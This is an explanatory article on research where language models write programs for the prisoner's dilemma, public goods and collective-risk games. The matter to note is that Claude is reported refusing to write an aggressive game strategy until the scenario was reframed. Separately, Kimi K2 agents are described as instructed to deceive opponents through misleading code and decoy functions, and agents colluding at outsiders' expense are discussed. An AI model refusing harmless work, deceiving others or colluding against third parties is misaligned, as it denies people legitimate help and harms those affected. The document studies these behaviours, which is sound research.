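Researchers can have a language model write a complete strategy before play instead of asking it for every move. They turn the strategy into a program and enter it in the tournament. The model takes no part in the matches. Its program, an LLM-written strategy, follows fixed code just as tit for tat does.

Willis and colleagues had models write whole strategies partly because earlier research had found that models play badly when choosing one move at a time and can fail to notice even an opponent that copies them. A model that writes a whole strategy can prepare for such opponents in advance. Many of the collected strategies included code to detect simple patterns.

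### Gains and losses

Having language models write programs makes long matches practical, because the programs choose their moves without further calls to the models. Willis and colleagues ran a round robin among 75 programs 20 times, and with 1,000 rounds per match, each run took 5.55 million moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros, who asked their models for each move, collected fewer than 32,000 moves in seven tournaments. For a study of Chinese models, Zúñiga Bolívar paid $39.90 to have four models write 1,800 strategies, and the matches then needed only ordinary computing. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) also uses model-written programs, for 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors.

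People can also check a program before they use it. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested this with 100 programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written for other games. Independent readers who saw only a plain-language description of each program correctly predicted its move in all 755 sampled situations. A model's stated plan is a weaker guide to how it will play, because the model may not follow it.

Researchers can also repeat a program's play exactly. A program without a random element always responds to the same history with the same move, and researchers can reproduce the moves of a program that has one by reusing its random seed. Programs also keep working the same way after the company behind the language model that wrote them has updated or withdrawn the model.

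The main drawback is that a program can't adapt beyond its code. If the code doesn't account for a certain kind of opponent, the program can't develop a new response during the match, whereas a model choosing each move could try to.

Coding errors are another problem. In *GENSTRAT*, four of the 40 programs credited to Gemma 4 31B were a default that always takes the first option. The researchers substituted this default after twice failing to extract a usable program from the model's output. Willis and colleagues repaired faulty programs by hand if the model's intention was clear, and otherwise had the model write a new strategy. Their programs therefore worked better than the models' unaided output would have.

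A program also may not reflect how the model would act. When Pal and colleagues asked GPT-4o for single moves, its answers matched grim trigger. Most of the programs it produced when Willis and colleagues asked for cooperative or neutral strategies roughly followed tit for tat. The instructions differed, so this isn't a clean comparison. A better test would give one model the same instructions for choosing moves and for writing a program, then compare its moves with the program's. None of the studies below did this.

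### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral programs

Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies with three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. They used three kinds of prompt:

- Direct: the prompt describes the game and asks for a strategy.
- Self-critique: the model also criticises its strategy and rewrites it.
- Story: the model plans for a situation such as a trade negotiation, with no mention of game theory, and then adapts its plan to the game.

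Each model wrote 25 strategies for each combination of attitude and prompt type. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for one of the original stories, which was about academic researchers who could share or hide their findings. The refusals stopped when Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering. GPT-4o then turned both models' strategies into Python code.

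The cooperative and neutral programs usually cooperated first and then played much like tit for tat. The aggressive ones usually opened by defecting, as suspicious tit for tat does, and some offered to cooperate after several rounds of mutual defection. With the direct prompt and no noise, the programs earned the following average points a round:

| Program | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
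|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4o, cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Claude, aggressive | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| Claude, cooperative | 1.41 | 2.99 | 2.98 |

GPT-4o's aggressive programs outscored the cooperative programs they played, 2.09 to 1.55, but a cooperative program would have earned 3 points against the same opponents. Playing aggressively earned more than cooperating only when the opponent was also aggressive.

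Willis and colleagues compared the programs with classic strategies by adding them to a field of 11 human-written strategies from a 1996 study, including tit for tat and random. Each model had three players, one each for its pools of aggressive, cooperative and neutral programs. Over 200 repetitions, the cooperative and neutral players did well and the aggressive ones did poorly. GPT-4o's aggressive player did much better when its programs came from the self-critique prompt. Willis and colleagues note that aggressive programs might do better against a different set of opponents.

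In the selection stage, the three attitudes competed only with one another, without the classic strategies, in a Moran process with 12 players and 100 runs per condition. With four players of each attitude and no noise, aggressive programs took over in 13 to 19 per cent of runs for GPT-4o and 4 to 16 per cent for Claude, depending on the prompt. Selection therefore worked against aggressive programs, which started with a 33 per cent share. With the direct prompt, cooperative programs won most often for both models, in 53 per cent of runs for GPT-4o and 49 per cent for Claude, but Claude's neutral programs were close behind at 47 per cent.

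The result depended more on the model when eight of the 12 players started out aggressive. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive programs took over in 66 per cent of runs, almost exactly their starting share, and Claude's in 36 per cent. Willis and colleagues explain that against GPT-4o's aggressive programs, another aggressive program earns 1.81 points and a cooperative one earns 1.55. Aggressive programs also earn more than cooperative ones against Claude's aggressive programs, but Claude's score so badly against everyone that a few cooperative players can displace them more easily.

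### What tit for tat and always defect would have done

These percentages are easier to judge beside a case that involves no language model. Suppose every aggressive player always defects and every cooperative or neutral player plays tit for tat, in the same 1,000-round matches. The standard formula for the Moran process then gives the following chances that always defect takes over:

| Starting numbers | No noise | 10% noise |
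|---|---|---|
| 4 always defect, 8 tit for tat | 1% | 17% |
| 8 always defect, 4 tit for tat | 20% | 54% |

Aggression therefore failed in matches without noise mostly because of the game, since long matches favour programs that reciprocate. The models contributed by writing something close to tit for tat when asked for a neutral strategy. This suggests a leaning towards cooperation, because a neutral strategy could also have cooperated half the time.

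The comparison also explains why cooperative and neutral programs won about equally often. If both play like tit for tat, they earn the same scores, so which one takes over depends on chance.

### Eight newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment twice in 2026. The May study covered GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models, 2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro. The August study covered one model from each of four Chinese laboratories: DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). As before, each model wrote 75 strategies per prompt and the Moran process had 12 players. This time there were 500 runs per condition. Each study had 48 conditions, which combined four models, three prompts, two starting mixes and two noise settings.

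The table gives the percentage of runs in which aggressive programs took over from an equal start. The first number in each cell is for runs without noise and the second is for runs with 10 per cent noise.

| Model | Direct | Self-critique | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025 study) | 14 / 16 | 19 / 28 | 13 / 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025 study) | 4 / 15 | 16 / 37 | 14 / 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 24 | 23 / 29 | 5 / 28 |
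| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 20 | 21 / 36 | 24 / 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 31 | 27 / 32 | 19 / 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 14 | 4 / 25 | 12 / 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 / 42 | 16 / 38 | 13 / 40 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 / 44 | 12 / 29 | 14 / 31 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 / 28 | 13 / 25 | 18 / 31 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 / 35 | 23 / 35 | 21 / 41 |

Without noise, the original finding held for every new model and prompt. Aggressive programs took over in at most 27 per cent of runs, clearly below their starting share of 33 per cent. With the direct prompt, Qwen3-Max's result was almost exactly what the classic strategies would have produced. Its aggressive programs never cooperated, and they took over in 1 per cent of runs from an equal start and 19 per cent from an aggressive majority, compared with 1 and 20 per cent for always defect.

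The finding mostly did not hold with noise. Noise increased the number of aggressive takeovers in all 30 comparisons in the table. Among the eight newer models, aggressive programs did clearly worse than their starting share of 33 per cent in only seven of 24 cases and clearly better in six, including all three of DeepSeek's. The other 11 results are close enough to 33 per cent that the differences could be due to chance.

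Noise alone would raise always defect's chance against tit for tat from 1 to 17 per cent, but most of the models' figures are well above 17 per cent. Either their aggressive programs were better than always defect, or their other programs coped less well than tit for tat with errors and aggression. The models also wrote separate programs for the noisy matches, so the two numbers in a cell come from different programs as well as different conditions.

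With noise and a starting share of 67 per cent, aggressive programs increased their share in three of 12 cases in the May study (two according to its text, but three in its table) and six of 12 in the August study. The highest share was 80 per cent, for GLM-5.1 with the story prompt.

### Why the headline counts mislead

Zúñiga Bolívar measures cooperative bias by counting how often cooperative programs won more runs than either other attitude, from an equal start without noise. They did so in ten of 12 cases in the May study and six of 12 in the August study. (The first version of the May study gave nine, because two sets of Gemini programs were incomplete, and the August study still uses that figure.)

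But aggressive programs came last or nearly last in all these cases, so the count mainly shows whether cooperative programs beat neutral ones, and many of those results were nearly tied. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's direct prompt counts as a neutral win because neutral programs won four more of the 500 runs than cooperative ones did. The gap between cooperative and neutral programs is clearly larger than chance would explain in only three of the 12 cases in May and two in August. Cooperative programs won all five, by the widest margin for GPT-5.4 Mini with self-critique (70 to 26 per cent).

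The two studies also differ in who wrote the code. In the May study, each model coded its own strategies, so a model could do badly because of poor reasoning about the game or poor programming. In the August study, GPT-5.4 Mini coded all the Chinese models' strategies, so differences in their programming ability did not affect the comparison between them. Zúñiga Bolívar says the original study had the same flaw as the May one, but Willis and colleagues used GPT-4o to code the strategies of both their models.

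As a check, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 recode about a tenth of the August strategies and ran the selection again. The leading attitude changed in five of the 12 cases, and cooperative wins rose from six to nine. Many cases were near-ties, so rerunning the original code might also have changed some of the leaders. With the direct prompt, the share of aggressive takeovers changed by at most 4 points, which Zúñiga Bolívar takes as evidence that this result doesn't depend on which model writes the code. But recoding all the strategies could have a larger effect.

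### Laboratories and prompts

The August study's main conclusion is that Chinese models don't behave as a single group. With the direct prompt and no noise, aggressive takeovers ranged from 1 per cent for Qwen to 9 per cent for DeepSeek, and four of the six pairs of laboratories differed significantly. The average across the four models was 5 per cent, the same as for the four in the May study. Zúñiga Bolívar tentatively sorts the laboratories into two that resist aggression, Qwen and Kimi, and two that yield to it, GLM and DeepSeek.

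That grouping does not hold with noise, where Qwen had the highest figure of any model, 44 per cent with the direct prompt. The averages are also no longer equal, at 37 per cent for the Chinese models and 22 per cent for the others. The different coding methods may account for part of that gap, so it is weak evidence about the models themselves.

In the May study, Zúñiga Bolívar says the results correlate most strongly with the provider, but the prompt mattered about as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive programs took over in 2 per cent of noiseless runs with the direct prompt and 23 per cent with self-critique. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results varied by 22 points across prompts, more than the four models differed from one another with the direct prompt.

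Self-critique increased aggressive takeovers in noiseless runs for all ten models. Willis and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous because a routine technique for improving a model's work also makes aggression more competitive. However, they attribute the improvement to the aggressive programs cooperating more. Two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive programs averaged 1.00 points a round against each other with the direct prompt, which means constant defection, but 2.43 after self-critique. A takeover by the self-critiqued programs is much less harmful, although both kinds count as aggressive wins.

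### Programs that read each other's code

In an open-source game, each program receives its opponent's source code and can use it to choose a move. This makes new kinds of agreement possible. For example, a program could cooperate with an exact copy of itself and defect against everything else. If both players submit this program, neither can gain by switching to another. But renaming a single variable in one copy would make both programs defect.

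Analysing code more flexibly has proved difficult. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) recounts that in an open tournament in 2013, attempts to analyse opponents' code failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored the code and played randomly.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how reliably language models can read strategies. They gave models the code of 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and strategy names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. The test covers only unprovoked defection, so a model could do well without understanding how a strategy retaliates.

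They then had Kimi K2, an open-weights model, write programs for a series of ten-round matches. Before each match, the model saw its opponent's previous code and the earlier results, and wrote a new program. It had one of three objectives:

- Payoff-maximising: get the highest score.
- Cooperative: get the highest score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but defend against exploitation.
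- Deceptive: get the highest score and mislead the opponent where that helps, including through the way the code looks.

Deception brought little advantage. All three types of agent scored best against cooperative agents, and the deceptive and payoff-maximising agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. Programs used the opponent's code most in the first match. After that, the model adapted mostly by rewriting its program between matches. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and converged on variants of tit for tat.

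Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used replicator dynamics to calculate which objectives would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents and a population of only deceptive agents were both stable, so neither type consistently beat the other. But "cooperative" and "deceptive" describe the agents' instructions, and a population of deceptive agents might cooperate most of the time if they also end up writing versions of tit for tat.

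In the Coin Game, by contrast, payoff-maximising agents displaced both other types from every starting mix. Two players in this game collect coloured coins on a small grid. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with opponents whose code was similar to their own. In ten 20-round matches, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves, and after 305 of 306 cases of mutual cooperation. This doesn't show that comparing code caused the cooperation, because the prompt also recommended cooperating at first and suggested tit for tat as a fallback. Two tit-for-tat programs would cooperate throughout without reading any code.

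### One program in detail

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner published a complete program that Kimi K2 wrote for the Coin Game with the deceptive objective. The model had studied its opponent's previous program and concluded that it always walked towards a coin chosen by a fixed rule. Paraphrased, its own program works like this:

1. List every move available.
2. For each one, predict where the opponent will go, assuming that it still follows the same rule.
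3. Work out which coins each player would collect.
4. Choose the move that gives the largest lead.

Among classic strategies, this program is closest to the Bayesian player once that player is certain of its opponent's type, because both assume the opponent follows a particular rule and play the best response to it. But the Bayesian player keeps updating its beliefs, while this program never checks its prediction against the opponent's moves. The prediction may also already be out of date, because the opponent writes a new program before each match.

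The code appears to contain two mistakes. Judging by its variable names, the program switches the players' positions when it predicts the opponent's move but does not switch their coins, so the prediction is based on the wrong colour preference. It also counts taking the opponent's coin as a 2-point gain in the lead, but under the rules the gain is 3 points.

The finished program also leaves out the planned deception. The model's written plan called for misleading comments and a decoy function that would make the program look like a simple coin-chaser. The code looks like an ordinary attempt to predict an opponent, so only the plan would lead a researcher to call this agent deceptive.

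Glass avoids such coding errors by using short texts as strategies instead of code. Claude Opus 4.6 reads two of these texts and decides what the first player would do. The game is simpler than the prisoner's dilemma. One player either splits a sum equally with the other or keeps it all, and then the two swap roles. Mirror, which shares only with players that would share with it, won against eight other strategies. It received a share from eight of the nine players, counting its own copy. The strategy that always shares came eighth, with shares from five players, and the one that always keeps the whole sum came last, with a share from one.

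Without code, the result depends partly on how the judge interprets the text. Mirror shares only if its opponent would, so when it plays a copy of itself, the text is consistent with both sharing or both refusing. Claude decided that both would share.

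## Larger groups and other games

In a two-player match, a player who answers a defection by defecting hurts only the defector. In a larger group, one move usually affects everyone, so a player can't punish a single defector without also hurting those who cooperated. A model that handles tit for tat well may therefore still play badly in a group.

Researchers often study this problem with the public goods game. Each player either keeps a sum or pays it into a shared pot. The pot grows by a fixed factor, and everyone then gets an equal share of it, including free riders, the players who paid nothing. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues used, the payoffs amount to giving each player 1 point and letting the pot grow by half. A player's score in one round is then:

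| | Both others contribute | One other contributes | Neither contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player contributes | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Player keeps the point | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Contributing lowers a player's own score by half a point, whatever the others do. Yet each of the three players earns 1.5 points if everyone contributes, and only 1 if nobody does.

### Punishing a free rider

Now take four players and a pot that doubles, the version that Willis and colleagues used in their 2026 study of large groups. A group counterpart of tit for tat contributes in the first round, and then contributes whenever enough of the others did so in the round before. A lenient version needs only one other contributor, while a strict version needs all three. Suppose three copies of one version play alongside a scripted free rider. From round two, they earn the following points a round:

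| Version | Each copy | Free rider |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Strict | 1 | 1 |

When the strict players stop contributing, the free rider loses 1.5 points a round and each of them loses half a point. The threat may persuade a player who foresees it, because everyone would earn 2 points if all four contributed. It can't persuade a player who learns only from the punishment, because by then each strict player is waiting for the other two, and none of them starts again.

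Willis and colleagues had models write programs in advance to play this game. They used hand-coded rules like these only for comparison, not as players. When asked for programs that put the group first, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote ones that were on average closest to the strict version, while those written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini were closer to the lenient one.

In a selection test, simulated users copied one another's model and attitude. In public goods games, 40 per cent of users ended with the collective attitude when groups had four players, but only 11 per cent did when groups had 64. Without selection, about half would have. Total payoffs, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 100 (the best), were 65 in the small groups and 4 in the large ones. Payoffs were also much lower in large groups in two other games, one with a shared target and one with a shared resource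 that players could exhaust.

In the public goods game, however, the return on contributions changed along with group size. The pot doubled in both cases, so a contributor got back half of its contribution in a group of four but only 3 per cent in a group of 64. To keep the return at half, the pot in the larger group would have to grow 32-fold. The result shows that cooperation is fragile when players get back little of what they contribute, which is common in large groups, but it doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

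Tewolde and colleagues' games allow a closer comparison between pairs and groups. In both their prisoner's dilemma and their three-player public goods game, a player facing grim trigger does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting if the continuation probability is one half or more. They set it at 0.8, so repetition should have supported cooperation equally well in both games. But the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, while GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game. When explaining their choices in the public goods game, they focused on their own score and wrote less about influencing the others. The researchers suspect that the prisoner's dilemma is easier because it is simpler or more common in training data. They included no scripted players and ran each combination of models only three times.

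Cooperation also weakened when partners changed every round. Averaged over four games, payoffs were 59 per cent of the way from universal defection to universal cooperation when models kept the same partners. With new partners each round, the figure was 32 per cent when models saw their partner's record, and 23 per cent when they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. Models even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. A model that reciprocates with a regular partner evidently won't necessarily reward strangers for treating others well.

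### A shared target with scripted partners

*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, from October 2026, put models in groups with scripted players. Its game, the collective-risk dilemma, comes from research on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds, every player adds 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability, called the risk. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units, or 2 a round.

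The table gives the average number of units a player would keep:

| Risk | All six pay 20 | Nobody pays | Five pay 20, one pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 36 | 18 for each payer, 36 for the other |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 10 for each payer, 20 for the other |
| 90% | 20 | 4 | 2 for each payer, 4 for the other |

The group benefits from reaching the target only when the risk is above 50 per cent. Even then, no player gains by being the only one to contribute.

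The researchers had one model play with five scripted partners. In each game, the partners all contributed nothing, all contributed 2, all contributed 4, or all copied the group's previous average. The researchers ran 1,000 of these games with five models, which weren't told that their partners followed fixed rules. Because the partners were scripted, the researchers could find the best play exactly by checking every possible sequence of ten moves.

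The model does best by contributing nothing if its partners also contribute nothing, because it can't reach the target alone, or if they always contribute 4, because they reach it without the model's help. If they always contribute 2, they supply 100 units, and the model should contribute the remaining 20 only if the risk is above 50 per cent.

The models played optimally in just 186 games, and in all of those the best play was the equal share. Optimal play is a strict standard, because a model can't know at first what its partners will do, and early payments may be a sensible way to encourage them. Payments after the outcome is settled are harder to defend. With partners who pay nothing, the target is out of reach from about round seven, even if everyone then pays the maximum. The next table shows the average total a model paid in each game, and how much of it was paid after the outcome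 was settled, with these partners and with those who always paid 4.

| Model | Partners pay nothing: total | Of which, after outcome settled | Partners pay 4: total | Of which, after outcome settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 11.1 | 32.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 12.1 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 15.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 0.0 |

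Three of the models almost always stopped paying once it could achieve nothing. Qwen and Grok kept paying, which helped neither them nor the group. The prompt listed past payments but not the running total, so arithmetic errors may partly explain why.

All the models except Grok responded much more to their partners than to the risk. Across the three kinds of partner that always paid a fixed amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in what these four models paid. The risk, alone or in combination with the partners, explained at most 5 per cent. If a model had always made the best reply, the risk would have explained half the variation.

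The same four models also paid about 20 units at every positive risk level when they played with copies of themselves. In the original experiment with people, by contrast, groups reached the target in half of their games at 90 per cent risk and in none at 10 per cent. Every model except Luna paid even when the risk was zero. Gemini and Grok groups always reached the target, but Gemini players were left with 20 units on average and Grok players with only 5, because Grok kept paying after the pool was full. A high cooperation rate can therefore reflect wasted payments.

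Some of these payments were due to the instructions, which included the statement that the group "must" reach the target and gave the players no goal of their own. When the researchers used neutral wording and added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude's payments at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. But both still paid about 20 units at 10 per cent risk. Only Luna's payments changed substantially between 10 and 90 per cent risk, rising from 7.7 units to 20.1.

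When asked separately under the original instructions, Claude, Gemini and Luna could usually identify which plan paid more on average, but they didn't play accordingly. A player who strongly dislikes the chance of losing everything might reasonably pay at 10 per cent risk, but that dislike can't explain paying when there is no risk. The games with scripted partners all used the original instructions, so we don't know how a clear personal goal would have changed them.

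### Joining a group of strangers

A model's behaviour may have different effects when it plays with five scripted partners than when most of the group behaves as it does. Melting Pot, an earlier DeepMind benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, tested agents with unfamiliar partners, known as a background population. The Concordia contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, applied the same approach to LLM agents in situations described in text.

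*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of test. In resident mode, copies of the tested agent form the majority, to test whether they keep cooperating when a few players behave differently. In visitor mode, the tested agent joins a majority of background players, to test whether it can recognise and adopt the group's way of cooperating. The organisers based background players on patterns such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. A researcher can predict a partner's next move less reliably from knowing that it is a naive altruist than from knowing that it plays tit for tat.

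All 25 teams that submitted agents had to use Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, and could change only the code around it, such as its memory. Their agents bargained over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, or negotiated an alliance between villages. The final tests used situations and partners that the teams hadn't seen, including some partners who weren't worth cooperating with.

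The average agent scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent. Situations that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during development, so they may have tuned the agents too closely to the practice situations. Smith and colleagues also attribute some failures to Gemma 2 itself, so the contest is weak evidence about newer models.

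The organisers chose situations in which an agent should do well only by finding gains for everyone, so its own score is meant to reflect the group's success. This doesn't hold in every game. With three lenient players in the four-player public goods game, a free rider earns 2.5 points instead of the 2 it would earn by contributing, while the group's total falls from 8 to 7. Researchers can tell exploitation from cooperation if they report both the agent's return and the group's.

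*Cooperation Without Adaptation* also mixed two models in one group, with one to five seats for each, but used no scripted players. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target. Groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. The Gemini players had contributed exactly their share, which left no surplus to cover the shortfall. Groups of Claude players could cover it because they tended to contribute slightly more. A scripted player that copied Qwen's contributions would show whether the majority can learn to compensate for them.

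The composition of the group also affects selection. Suppose the risk is 90 per cent and one of six equal payers withholds its last 2 units. The pool ends at 118, and that player's expected savings fall from 20 units to 2.2. The other five can expect to keep an average of 2 units, so the player who caused the failure still scores best in its group.

The researchers calculated what would happen if players copied those with higher scores. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen, which paid less than the others in its group. With the resulting mix of models, groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games at 90 per cent risk, compared with 76 per cent if all five models had been equally common. In a population of 30, players also compared themselves with members of successful groups, and selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk but Qwen at low risk.

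### Networks and human behaviour

On a network, each player may have several neighbours but choose only one move for all of them, so defecting against one means defecting against all. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used this form of the prisoner's dilemma to compare models with people from an earlier experiment. One network was a regular grid of 625 players, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. A player earned 7 points for mutual cooperation with a neighbour, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing against a defector, whichever move the player chose.

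The researchers first tried nine open-weight models on the grid and found large differences in cooperation. They chose a version of Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average was closest to the human one. As in the human groups, its cooperation fell early and then levelled off. But choosing the closest of nine models makes a similar average less impressive, and the match was still only approximate:

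| Network | People: average | People: spread | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Varied numbers of neighbours | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |

The spread is the standard deviation of individual players' cooperation rates, in percentage points. On the grid, people differed from one another much more than the copies of Llama 4 did.

Even an exact match in the average cooperation rate could hide such differences. If 40 per cent of players always cooperate and the rest always defect, the group has the same average as one in which everybody cooperates at random 40 per cent of the time. A policy that made people respond to their neighbours might affect the two groups very differently, so a simulation that reproduced only the average would be a poor guide to its effects.

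Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also measured how a player's next move depended on how many neighbours had cooperated. The model's average cooperation rate was roughly human, but it did not respond to its neighbours as people did. On the grid, its chance of cooperating again after a cooperative move typically differed from the human figure by about 40 percentage points. After a defection, its response to neighbours' cooperation was the opposite of people's.

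Only some runs included scripted players, who made up a fixed share of the group and chose at random. With 20 per cent random players, the typical error after a cooperative move on the grid fell from about 40 points to 26. Random players cooperate half the time, so replacing a fifth of the grid with them would raise average cooperation from 29 to 33 per cent even if no model changed its behaviour. The smaller error therefore doesn't show that the model had started to play more like a person. Researchers would need to report the model's moves separately from the random players' moves to show how it responds to them.

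### Rival teams

Competition between groups could make cooperation within them more attractive. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested this with six players, all using the same small model, and no scripted players. In one version, there were no teams and everyone played everyone else. In the other two, the players were split into two teams of three. They met only rivals in one of these versions, and both teammates and rivals in the other. The table shows how often they cooperated.

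| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

For Qwen and Phi-4, cooperation was highest when players met both teammates and rivals, and it was higher between teammates than between rivals. Tonini and Galke conclude that competition between teams can encourage cooperation. Cogito didn't follow the pattern, which they tentatively attribute to its weaker understanding of the game.

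However, the goal in the instructions also changed. Players without teams were told to seek the highest personal score, while those who met both teammates and rivals were told to seek the highest personal and group scores. Two teammates face no dilemma over the group score, because cooperating always raises it. With the payoffs in the prompt, they earn their team 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. (The paper's payoff table gives slightly different numbers, but the conclusion is the same.) The models may simply have followed the new goal, with no effect from rivalry.

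Qwen and Phi-4 also cooperated more in first rounds, when players didn't know whether they faced a teammate. But two of each player's five opponents were teammates, so a player with a team goal had some reason to cooperate with an unidentified opponent. A better test would keep the goal the same and have the model play against tit for tat twice, with that opponent labelled first as a teammate and then as a rival. Any consistent difference in how the model played would then have to come from the label.

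### Harm to outsiders

The scores in all these games count only how players affect one another. Two sellers, for example, might play the usual prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means keeping prices high. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises their combined score from 2 points a round to 6. If their customers lose 6 points a round from the higher prices, sellers and customers together are 2 points worse off, but the tournament score would still show perfect cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues warn of this kind of collusion, in which agents cooperate at the expense of overall welfare.

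Agents can also harm others without cooperating. Willis and colleagues cite web crawlers that competed to collect training data for language models and overloaded small code-hosting sites, some of which went offline. A higher cooperation rate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a better outcome for people outside the game.

Researchers could include outsiders by giving the customers their own score and reporting it to the model in only some matches. Tit for tat would be a useful opponent because it would keep prices high as long as the model did. If the model lowered its prices only when it could see the customers' losses, this would show that it took those losses into account.
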